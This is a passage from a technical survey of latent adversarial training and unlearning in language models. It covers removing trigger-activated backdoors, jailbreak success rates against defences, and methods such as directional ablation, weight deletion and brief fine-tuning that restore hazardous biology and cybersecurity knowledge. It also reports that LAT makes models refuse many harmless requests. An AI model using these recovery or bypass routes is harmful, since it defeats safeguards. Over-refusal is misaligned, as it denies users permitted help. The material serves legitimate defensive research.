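Backdoors, also called trojans, are hard to train away because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't produce examples of the bad behaviour. Earlier work on "sleeper agents" trained a model to misbehave when the prompt suggested the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues started with five backdoored models from a public competition. Each was normally harmless but gave harmful help when the prompt contained its own secret keyword. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to prefer one over the other. The pairs came from a public dataset of harmless and harmful replies, so training used neither the keywords nor the backdoored models' own output. In the LAT version, the adversary perturbed activations at layers 4, 12,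 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful reply, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the harmless one despite the perturbation.

They repeated both versions with guessed triggers, which a team in the competition had reconstructed. A separate reward model scored the replies, with higher scores for more harmless ones. These are the averages over the five models:

| Training | Reward with the real trigger | Reward without it |
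|---|---|---|
| None | −9.3 | 2.2 |
| DPO | −6.3 | 4.0 |
| DPO and LAT | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| DPO, guessed triggers | −5.0 | 3.8 |
| DPO and LAT, guessed triggers | 2.6 | 3.7 |

DPO alone mostly failed, and it left one of the five backdoors slightly stronger than before. Adding guessed triggers to the training helped little. With LAT, the reward rose to zero or above in all five models, with or without guessed triggers. This is the strongest result in the paper, because DPO mostly failed here without the latent adversary, whereas against jailbreaks the adversary slightly improved a defence that already worked. By contrast, the untargeted LAT that Casper and colleagues had tried on trojans entrenched them in some configurations.

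The triggers still seem to have some effect. After DPO with LAT, the average reward was 1.9 with the trigger and 3.9 without it, and in the worst case it was 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without. Part of this gap may come from putting an odd string in the prompt, but the backdoored behaviour could also be weaker without being gone. Nobody retrained these models to see whether the backdoor came back quickly.

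Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem goes further than their experiment supports. They knew roughly what the backdoor did (it produced harmful answers), so they could give the adversary a suitable target. A developer looking for a backdoor that quietly inserts faulty code, for example, might not think to include that behaviour in the training pairs.

LAT only slightly reduced these models' general knowledge. MMLU scores usually fell by less than one point relative to DPO, though one model trained with guessed triggers dropped from 46.4% to 44.1%.

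### Forgetting Harry Potter

For unlearning, the adversary is used to recover the forgotten text. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to three existing methods. The first, by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, was designed to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on a version with generic names and details. Sheshadri and colleagues added a loss that pushes the model away from the original text, then trained the model on both losses while the adversary perturbed its activations to make that text as likely as possible.

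To measure how much the model still knew about the Harry Potter books, GPT-4 scored its completions of openings related to them. A completion earned a full point if it mentioned details unique to Harry Potter and a fifth of a point if it mentioned only typical themes such as wizards. The test was repeated in Spanish, with a jailbreak prompt, and with a summary or a short extract of the books in the prompt.

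| Average familiarity (%) | Plain | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Extract | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.3 | 68.3 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 70.5 | 46.7 |
| Original method | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 46.3 |
| With the added loss | 4.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 45.6 |
| With the added loss and LAT | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 43.9 |

The original method had already suppressed most of the familiarity. LAT reduced what remained, most clearly in Spanish and when the prompt included a summary, but it lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points compared with the same method without it. One variant limited the adversary to perturbations that follow the natural variation in the activations and trained only LoRA corrections. It suppressed less familiarity but also lowered the MMLU score less. All these tests measure what the model writes, so we can't tell from them whether its weights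 still encode the plot.

### Hazardous knowledge and the relearning test

The other two unlearning methods targeted the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests, in Zephyr-7B. One was a form of gradient ascent, which trains the model to make each token of the forget set unlikely. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token $j$ while the perturbation $\delta$ is in place. The adversary and the model then minimise opposing losses:

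$$\mathcal{L}_{attack} = -\sum_j \log p_j, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{forget} = -\sum_j \log(1 - p_j)$$

Suppose the model already gives a hazardous token a probability of only 0.2. The forget loss on that token is 0.22, so ordinary training has little left to correct. If the adversary can raise the probability to 0.9 with a small perturbation, the loss rises to 2.30, and training now has to suppress knowledge that was still easy to recover.

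With RMU, the adversary has the same goal, but the model trains on RMU's own loss with the perturbation in place.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested relearning by briefly retraining each unlearned model on just two examples from the forget set, which requires access to the weights. They recorded each model's best WMDP score across several checkpoints. The last column of the table, calculated from the scores, shows what share of the gap between the unlearned and original models retraining closed.

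| Model | MMLU | Biology, before → after relearning | Cybersecurity, before → after relearning | Gap closed (biology, cybersecurity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 59.9 | 62.5 | 43.2 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0 | 37.4 → 63.0 | 30.1 → 42.2 | 102%, 92% |
| Gradient ascent and LAT | 56.6 | 26.9 → 55.4 | 29.6 → 40.0 | 80%, 76% |
| RMU | 59.2 | 31.9 → 50.3 | 28.4 → 35.0 | 60%, 45% |
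| RMU and LAT | 58.0 | 25.0 → 43.0 | 24.4 → 31.0 | 48%, 35% |

Before relearning, LAT clearly helped. It reduced RMU's scores on hazardous knowledge to about 25%, the level of guessing, but also lowered MMLU by 1.2 points and AGIEval, a set of exam questions, by 2.1 points. LAT helped gradient ascent even more, suppressing more of the hazardous knowledge while greatly reducing the harm to MMLU.

Models trained with LAT scored lower after relearning in all four comparisons, but the same brief retraining restored about as many points with LAT (15.9 on average) as without it (15.7). Relearning closed an average of 59.9% of the gap with LAT and 74.7% without it, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as a sign that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. The percentage is lower with LAT mainly because those models started from lower scores and so had a larger gap to close.

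The results are good evidence that none of these methods removed the knowledge. Two texts can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so most of the recovered ability must have survived in the weights.

The remaining 40% of the gap also can't be read as the share that LAT removed. The test used only two examples and at most 20 steps, so a longer retraining run might recover more. To measure how much was gone, the researchers would have needed to give the same retraining to a control model that never learned the material. The differences between RMU with and without LAT are also noisy. After relearning, the biology score was 50.3% for RMU alone (standard error 5.8 points) and 43.0% for RMU with LAT (standard error 7.4 points). The comparison for gradient ascent is much firmer. In a later benchmark, RMU with LAT did worse than RMU alone, so the modest advantage LAT gave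 RMU in this test may not be general.

### LAT as a baseline in 2026

Later researchers have mostly used LAT as a baseline for evaluating their own new methods. Their comparisons cover newer models and more attacks than the 2024 experiments did, but researchers may tune their own methods more carefully than the baselines.

LAT performed best in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), which compared five defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using six jailbreak attacks. Three of the attacks adapted to each defended model. The paper's own method finds a direction in the activations that the model relies on to refuse, deletes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It does this ten times, so that refusal comes to depend on several directions.

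The average attack success rate was about 28% for the undefended models, 2.1% with LAT and 1.6% with the new method. The difference between LAT and the new method was just short of statistical significance, and LAT had the lower rate on two of the five models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. LAT also did much better than CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues' method, which perturbs only the input embeddings and averaged 4.5%. This suggests that attacking deeper activations helps more than the 2024 results on Llama-2 showed.

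In these tests, LAT was weakest against PAIR, which had also been the most successful attack on Mistral with RR. PAIR succeeded against LAT 15.0% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 17.5% on Gemma-2-9B, but at most 4.0% of the time against the new method on any model.

LAT also made the models refuse more harmless requests. They answered 77.6% of harmless prompts on average, against 88.5% with the new method. Most of the loss came from XSTest, whose prompts only sound harmful. Llama-2 had answered 72% of these before training and answered 10% afterwards, while Qwen2.5-14B dropped only from 94% to 86%. (With 50 prompts in this part of the test, one prompt is worth two percentage points.)

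A different weakness appears in a comparison by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. They used the average StrongREJECT score over all replies, from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. LAT lowered it sharply for most attacks. For GCG, the score fell from 49.9 to 6.9 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.3 to 9.7 on Mistral-7B. But against CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task, LAT achieved very little:

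| CodeChameleon score | Original | LAT | Best of three other baselines | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 8.9 |

Chen and colleagues blame the adversary's fixed target for gaps in training. A targeted adversary always pushes the model towards a prepared harmful reply, usually one that complies directly, so training rarely covers cases where the model complies by writing code, playing a role or switching language. Their own adversary has no target reply. It learns many directions in an early layer's activations and favours those that have a strong effect on a later layer, with each direction's effect consistent across requests and different from the others'.

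To test the explanation, they varied only the number of directions on Qwen2.5-7B. Training with one targeted direction made the model safer than training without an adversary, but clearly less safe than training with 512 varied ones. The 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, so variety seems to matter more than the number of attacks. A targeted adversary need not be narrow, though, since a developer could give it a wider range of harmful replies.

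On all three models, LAT caused more refusals of harmless requests than any other defence in this comparison. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 21.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.0% to 38.4% for Llama-3-8B, and from 1.2% to 4.7% for Mistral-7B. General ability declined less, with average scores on three academic benchmarks falling by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

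### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

LAT sets a model's behaviour during training, whereas a defence that acts while the model is running can be turned up or down. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* introduced one such defence, CC-Delta. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. CC-Delta compares the features on a harmful request with those on the same words inside a jailbreak prompt. It then finds the features that change most reliably and shifts them back during use, without changing the model's weights.

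The researchers tested 12 jailbreaks on four models and also trained LAT and RR for comparison. Safety is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score. Utility is the average of MMLU, IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) and the fluency of the replies. The table shows CC-Delta at the strongest setting that kept each of these three measures within 10 points of the original model's score.

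| Safety / utility | Original | CC-Delta | RR | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 83.2 / 34.6 | 91.3 / 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 99.3 / 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 99.8 / 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 86.2 / 50.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

LAT was safer than RR on three of the four models, and on Qwen it beat this setting of CC-Delta on both safety and utility. On Llama-3.1 it blocked almost everything but cut the IFEval score from 84.5% to 17.4% and the MMLU score from 68.2% to 58.7%. CC-Delta could reach similar safety on that model with much less loss of utility.

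The utility scores understate how well RR preserves general ability, because the researchers judged fluency on replies to harmful requests, and RR often turns those replies into gibberish. RR's fluency score on Gemma-2-2B was 0.9%, while its MMLU score hardly changed. The choice of prompts doesn't explain LAT's poor result on Llama-3.1, since IFEval and MMLU contain ordinary tasks.

That result is still hard to reconcile with the other comparisons. On Llama-3-8B, a close relative, Coalson and Hong found that LAT lowered average accuracy on six general benchmarks only from 61.2% to 59.1%, and Chen and colleagues found a similarly small loss. The training set-up may explain the difference. The formula for LAT in the sparse-autoencoder comparison lacks the term for harmless text that Sheshadri and colleagues used to limit side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the method sensitive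 to the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation, so a developer can't assume that settings that work on one model will be safe on another.

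## Whether the suppressed computation survives inside the model

The scores in these comparisons measure what a model writes. Researchers have also tested what the activations and weights still contain, mostly for RMU, sometimes for LAT, and very rarely for RR.

### Why an orthogonal activation may have lost nothing

RR's forget loss reaches zero when the tuned activation is at right angles to the original. Suppose the tuned model simply turned every harmful activation $(x, y)$ into $(y, -x)$. The dot product of the two vectors is

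$$x \times y + y \times (-x) = 0$$

so the loss would be zero on every harmful text. But this rule only rotates the plane by a quarter turn. The activations $(3, 4)$ and $(1, 2)$ become $(4, -3)$ and $(2, -1)$, which are exactly as far apart as before, and a quarter turn the other way restores both. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the same rule works on the entries taken two at a time.

A probe trained on the rotated activations could recover the information in them as accurately as one trained on the originals. But a probe trained before the rotation would fail on them, and so would the model's own later layers if they were still fitted to the old arrangement. The model could then stop giving harmful answers without losing any information.

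Nobody has shown that RR learns such a rotation. Zou and colleagues found that the new activations often have a much larger norm too, so the real change is more complicated than a rotation. But the loss would be zero both in the rotated model and in a model whose new activations contained nothing useful, so a low loss is not evidence that RR erased the computation.

RMU comes closer to erasing information, at least at one layer. If every hazardous token had exactly the target activation, no probe at that layer could distinguish one hazardous text from another. In practice the activations differ slightly from the target, and those differences can carry information. Activations in earlier layers need not become alike at all. Li and colleagues trained feed-forward blocks in only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so whatever hazardous biology the other 29 layers encode is still in their weights.

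*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edited models to change which sport they associated with certain athletes, then used probes to look for the original sport. After some edits, the early layers still represented it almost perfectly. Edits that targeted the components that look up the fact left the least of this information intact.

RR and RMU are both meant to disrupt the model's processing of hazardous text and leave harmless text alone. The model must still be able to tell the two apart for this to work, so neither method can erase all of the model's knowledge of a hazardous subject, such as dangerous virology. Recognising a subject takes much less knowledge than answering questions about it, however, so this doesn't show that the whole capability survives.

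### How RMU floods the residual stream

In 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai spent a few days comparing the activations of Zephyr-7B with those of its RMU version. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations were similar until the layer that RMU targets, where the RMU model's activations pointed in a very different direction and had a much larger norm. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU mostly works by adding one large vector of "junk" to the residual stream whenever the text is hazardous. The later layers can't process the result properly, so the model writes gibberish.

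They tested this with directional ablation, deleting one junk direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. This required access to the weights and the original model. The model then wrote coherently about hazardous subjects again, and its activations became much more like the original's. It regained about 71% of the WMDP score it had lost to RMU in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

Arditi and Chughtai therefore divide RMU's effect into two parts. The shallow part is the junk, which hides knowledge that the model still has. The deeper part is whatever keeps the score from fully recovering once the junk is removed. In one example, the repaired model answered a question about drug resistance fluently but denied the existence of a mutation that the original model had named.

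They suspect that the deeper part comes from repurposed neurons. RMU changes what a neuron in the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, but not what activates it. A neuron that activates on hazardous biology may now add junk where it used to add something useful, and deleting the junk doesn't restore the useful contribution. The guess is reasonable, but their preliminary tests of it were inconclusive.

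The result carries over to at least one other model. *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), a blog post based on an undergraduate thesis, deleted a single direction from an RMU version of Gemma-2-2B and recovered 74.2% of the lost score in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity. The deleted direction was the average of two directions found separately for biology and cybersecurity, which were closely aligned, with a cosine above 0.8 at many layers. Deleting a random direction at right angles to it recovered almost nothing, so the effect isn't a general consequence of tampering with the activations.

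duahaulaplanh also used a sparse autoencoder to ask which of the model's features build the junk direction. In the original model, the features most aligned with it concerned generic matters such as syntax and programming. In the RMU model, they included features for infectious diseases and medical imaging. This is direct evidence, though from one small model, that RMU relies on the model's understanding of the subject it is supposed to forget. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) gives a similar account, in which RMU first detects the hazardous prompt and then overwrites the residual stream.

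### RMU compared with ordinary safety training

Łucki and colleagues tested RMU much more thoroughly, and they included a control that earlier work had lacked. Łucki and colleagues wanted to know whether unlearning differs in kind from teaching a model to refuse. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B:

- the public RMU model
- a model trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), a general unlearning method related to gradient ascent, which treats hazardous answers as replies to avoid and adds a retain loss
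- a model trained with DPO to refuse questions on the hazardous subjects, as the example of ordinary safety training

For the last two, GPT-4 wrote questions based on the WMDP papers. The safety-trained model learned to prefer one of 80 stock refusals over the correct answer on hazardous subjects, and the reverse on harmless ones. All three models then scored close to chance on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP.

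Łucki and colleagues counted unlearning as a failure if any method could recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that have little to do with the hazardous knowledge. All their recovery methods assume an attacker who has the weights. The table gives percent accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Safety training |
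|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Best readout from the layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Directional ablation | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

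With directional ablation, the RMU model scored 64.7%, slightly more than the original. The ablation didn't train the model, and it deleted the same directions for every question, so it can't have supplied hundreds of different answers. The knowledge must have been in the weights already. The ablation didn't harm general ability, as the MMLU score was 57.3%, compared with 57.1% before.

This result also suggests that, at least on this model and test, most of what looked like deeper unlearning in Arditi and Chughtai's account was probably suppression that a single direction did not fully capture. Deleting their single direction throughout the network gave 54.2% in the same comparison, recovering about 70% of the lost score. Łucki and colleagues allowed a different direction at each layer and recovered all of it. Such suppression may also explain the quarter to a third of the score that stayed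 lost in Gemma-2-2B, which duahaulaplanh attributes to a genuine change in the weights.

The weight-deletion test supports the same conclusion. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score by 24 points. Deleting weights can't add knowledge of biology, so the deleted weights must have been blocking knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

Fine-tuning on harmless data was nearly as effective as ablation. Ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design, brought the RMU model back to 61.6% and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. People often fine-tune open models this much in ordinary use, so someone could undo the protection accidentally.

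NPO held up best in most of these tests, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, while RMU lowered it by one, and ablation lowered the NPO model's score by another 6.5 points, so some of NPO's apparent resistance may reflect damage to the model. Suppressed knowledge was easier to read from the safety-trained model than from the RMU model, but harder to restore by ablation. On this evidence, RMU hides knowledge differently from refusal training but isn't clearly better protection against someone who has the weights.

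Multiple-choice scores can overstate how much capability an attacker recovers. When Łucki and colleagues placed optimised text before a question, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident. The tests mostly measured whether the model could pick the right option from four, which is easier than explaining the answer.

### Why a readout can fail while the capability survives

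Reading the RMU model's layers directly with the logit lens gives only 31.8% accuracy, although the same model scores 64.7% after ablation. The logit lens multiplies the activation after an intermediate layer by the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer. The answer is the letter from A to D with the highest score. In the original model, this method gives correct answers from about layer 19 of 32.

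The model computes the answer to a question as the text passes through its layers. If RMU corrupts the residual stream at layer 7, the later layers never compute the answer, so a readout at layer 19 can't recover it. The weights of those later layers are unchanged, though, so they will still compute the answer if they get a clean input.

Suppose that the useful part of an activation is $(3, 4, 0)$ and RMU adds junk of size 100 in the third direction. Transformer blocks rescale their input, here to length one for simplicity:

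$$(3, 4, 100) \rightarrow (0.03,\ 0.04,\ 0.999) \qquad\qquad (3, 4, 0) \rightarrow (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$$

The junk in the third entry causes the rescaling to shrink the useful entries to a twentieth of their usual size, so the next block can barely respond to them. Deleting the third entry before the rescaling restores them completely. The useful part was still present at the layer containing the junk, but later layers did not compute their usual results from it.

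The logit lens can also miss information present in an unfamiliar form, as the rotation example suggests. A trained probe is more flexible, but Li and colleagues' probes also failed to recover the knowledge from RMU models. Both failures are good evidence that the activations don't contain a finished answer in an accessible form, but they provide little evidence about whether the weights could produce one.

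### How much of this applies to Representation Rerouting

All the ablation and readout results so far concern RMU. Łucki and colleagues did not test RR and mention circuit breakers only as related work. RR has no fixed target vector, so deleting one direction might undo much less of it than of RMU. The RepE attack that Zou and colleagues tried on RR shifts activations in a direction linked to refusal, not the direction in which RR displaces them, so it isn't equivalent to the RMU ablation.

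The main evidence that RR leaves the capability in place is that some attacks succeed without changing the model's weights, such as the multi-turn conversations used by Bullwinkel and colleagues and the altered input embeddings used by Schwinn and Geisler. These attacks show that the circuit-broken model could still produce the content, but they don't show how much of the original capability remains.

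RR's design also makes it likely that much of the suppressed computation survives. Its LoRA corrections in Llama-3-8B stop at layer 20, so the last 11 layers are unchanged. If they received the original model's activations, they would produce exactly the same outputs as in the original model.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, show that something similar happens even when fine-tuning has changed the later layers. They replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of its precursor, then let the later fine-tuned layers finish the reply. The method requires the weights of both models. They tested it on six pairs, each consisting of a base model and a version trained to be safe and helpful.

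Refusals of harmful requests fell almost to zero in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and by about half in three of the others. The replies mostly remained fluent, except in Llama-2, where about half were degenerate. The refusal rate had fallen halfway to the base model's level after only 31% of the layers in Llama-2 and Mistral, but after 88% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B. When the drop came early, more than half of the safety-trained layers still ran afterwards but did not restore the refusals.

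Sharma and Trivedi report that the same intervention, with replacement activations from a model that never unlearned anything, brings back unlearned knowledge. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge survives than directional ablation provides, because the replacement activations may supply the missing information. The experiment shows that the later layers can still use such information, but the earlier layers might no longer be able to produce it. As Sharma and Trivedi point out, it also doesn't establish where in the network fine-tuning installed the new behaviour.

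### What LAT does to the refusal direction

In the toy model of LAT, deleting the refusal signal showed whether training had strengthened refusal or removed the harmful computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* describes roughly this test on three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the ordinary safety-tuned model, one with further adversarial training on its input embeddings, and one trained with LAT perturbations at layer 4.

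The researchers first looked at how each model represents refusal. They computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless instructions in each of 100 pairs, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences vary most. If one direction accounts for most of the variance, the model distinguishes harmful instructions from harmless ones in much the same way across pairs.

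| Llama-2-7B-chat | Variance in the first component | In the first two | Refusals after deleting the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 49.4% | 54.2% | 20.4% |
| Embedding adversary | 43.8% | 48.6% | 38.1% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 74% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated refusal, although the researchers had expected its perturbations to spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to delete. Deleting the LAT model's refusal direction was the most effective way to suppress refusal in all three models. However, the LAT model resisted deletion of the ordinary model's direction better than the ordinary model did. An attacker who reuses a known direction would therefore do worse against LAT, but one who has the LAT model's weights could extract its direction and do at least as well as before.

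With its refusal signal deleted, the LAT model refused only 16.9% of 520 harmful requests. The difference from the model with ordinary safety tuning is small enough to be chance, but both models clearly still depended on a removable refusal signal. This is much more consistent with LAT strengthening refusal than with it removing the harmful computation. However, the study measured only whether the models accepted requests, not how accurate or useful their answers were.

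The experiment also tested an early version of LAT, following Casper and colleagues. The targeted version from Sheshadri and colleagues perturbs several layers and trains directly against a harmful reply, so it might leave less of the suppressed computation intact. The results make it look less likely that LAT removes this computation, but they can't rule that out for the targeted version.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) examined whole circuits, the sets of connections within a network that produce a particular behaviour. Elimadi trained copies of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, on the same billion tokens with and without an adversary. The adversary perturbed the token embeddings, as in CAT, so the study did not test LAT in the hidden layers.

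The task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Both models got more than 99% of such sentences right. Elimadi then counted how many of the network's 32,491 connections were needed to reproduce a given share of each model's performance:

| Share of performance reproduced | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
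| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The counts are approximate because they come from a coarse grid, but the gap at 90% and 95% also appeared in every other adversarially trained model that passed the robustness checks. Adversarial training can evidently reorganise a computation inside the network rather than just add a check in front of an unchanged model. On a second task, comparing years, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.44, which suggests that the training can also weaken abilities nobody targeted. But both tasks are harmless, and the models never learned to suppress either, so the results don't show what happens to a harmful computation under LAT.

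### Suppressed features in very small networks

Nobody knows exactly which weights in a large language model hold a piece of knowledge, so some researchers have studied suppression in networks small enough to trace every contribution.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input $x$ has 16 features, most of them absent at any time, and the compressed state $h$ has only four entries:

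$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

The features have to share space, and in the main experiments features A and B point in opposite directions along one line, so deleting that line from $h$ would destroy both. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting B while still reporting the other 15 features.

With the encoder $E$ held fixed, training mostly lowered B's output until the ReLU cut it off at zero. Restoring a single number, B's bias, to its earlier value raised the output's score for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The recovery was only partial, since the network detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

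They also tried a change that made B's output larger without restoring the right signal. The network then reported B mainly when A was present, and its score fell to 0.159. An intervention that makes a silent output active again is therefore not enough to show recovery. The output also has to stay low when the feature is absent. (The WMDP results pass a version of this check, because a model can raise its score only by choosing the right option.)

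When the encoder could also change, the result was closer to removal. The length of B's contribution to $h$ fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe did little better than chance. The linear probe alone would have wrongly suggested that the information was gone, because a more flexible probe still detected B. That probe's score fell from 0.931 to 0.722, however, and a small amount of noise was enough to make it fail.

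The cause of this weakening is surprising. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B, shrank B's contribution almost as far, to 0.0025. Training only B's output left it at 0.176. Samanta and colleagues explain that B's contribution disturbs the other predictions without helping them. If $v$ is that contribution, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance of B and $n$ the number of outputs, the disturbance adds

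$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^{\top} H v$$

to the error, where $H$ measures how strongly each direction affects the retained predictions. Training on those predictions therefore shrinks the parts of $v$ that interfere with them and leaves the rest alone. The derivation assumes that B is independent of the other features and that the rest of the network stays fixed.

When Samanta and colleagues set B to zero in the training inputs, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. This may matter for RR and RMU, because their retain sets deliberately leave out hazardous text. If the analogy holds, training on such a set would do little to weaken the hazardous features. But they caution that they haven't shown that language models behave this way.

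In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks that learn logical formulas, such as "these four inputs are all true, or those four are". Each clause of the formula stands for a concept and is directly visible in the first layer's weights. They erased one clause by three methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to get that clause wrong. Task-vector erasure subtracts the weight change that would strengthen the clause. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses only.

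After gradient ascent, the network no longer detected the clause at all, but the weights encoding it pointed in almost the same direction as before. Their cosine distance from the original weights was at most 0.002, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Task-vector erasure also left these weights nearly unchanged. In the distilled network, the distance was about 1, so the old encoding was gone.

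The researchers then trained the networks further on data without the erased clause. Within 60 passes through the data, the clause came back in 46% of the networks treated with gradient ascent and 83% of those treated with task vectors, but in none of the distilled ones. During recovery, the weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during erasure. Random drift wouldn't do that, so training on the remaining clauses seems to return the shared weights to their old arrangement. This may explain why ten harmless examples restored so much of the RMU model's knowledge, though a language model is far more complicated and RMU wasn't among the methods tested.

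### Tests with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders make a related test possible in larger networks. Jang, Lee and colleagues used one to restore the features of a forgotten class in image classifiers. They retrained one model from a pretrained checkpoint without any pictures of birds, and it recognised none of the test birds. When they restored the bird features, its accuracy rose to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Even retraining had apparently left the general features from pretraining in place. Accuracy stayed at zero throughout only with a method that reset some of the layers.

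The test may exaggerate how much survives. Jang and colleagues took the feature values from the original model and amplified the difference tenfold, so some of the restored information came from outside the unlearned model. They also measured restoration on pictures of the forgotten class, which doesn't show whether the altered model would also label other pictures as birds. Their result is stronger evidence that the later layers can still respond to bird features than that the earlier layers still produce them.

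In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget real people, until it gave no correct answers about them or as few as training could achieve. Then, without using borrowed activations, they read words off the model's activation at each person's name and counted how many related to that person. With gradient ascent, the share of related words was virtually unchanged, so the activations still pointed to facts the model had stopped giving.

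Their own method, which is similar to LUNAR, changes the activations directly by weakening features that are active for people the model has learned about and strengthening those active for invented people. This greatly reduced the share of related words in the middle and later layers. In a separate comparison that limited the damage to other knowledge, the model's accuracy on questions about the people targeted for unlearning fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, compared with 56.9% for the best version of RMU.

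The persistence of related words after gradient ascent is stronger evidence than their disappearance under the new method. The word count uses the same kind of readout as the logit lens, which found almost nothing in the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues later restored in full. To show that the new method removes knowledge, someone would have to try to restore it and fail.

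## How much suppressed knowledge returns after brief retraining

A defence that holds against every prompt may still fail after brief retraining. This matters even for models that customers can't download, because some companies let customers fine-tune them. Retraining also helps test whether the knowledge is still in the model. If a model recovers most of its WMDP score after training on a few texts that don't contain the answers, the answers must have come from its own weights.

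### What the speed of return can show

Relearning speed alone is hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that earlier tests had no reliable baseline, so no particular number of training steps could distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. A developer can also make a model slow to fine-tune without removing any knowledge from it.

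The content of the retraining data matters more than the amount. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, so a complete answer key to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions holds only about 2,500 bits, and a small set of documents could in principle teach a model everything on the test. Documents that don't contain the answers can't have supplied them, however many there are. The best check is a control model, like the one Jain and colleagues used for plot twists.

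*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes one explanation of why so little retraining can recover suppressed knowledge. NPO, one of the methods that Łucki and colleagues tested, leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where the training loss is low but rises steeply when the weights move slightly. A small weight change can then undo the forgetting.

### Eight methods and one score

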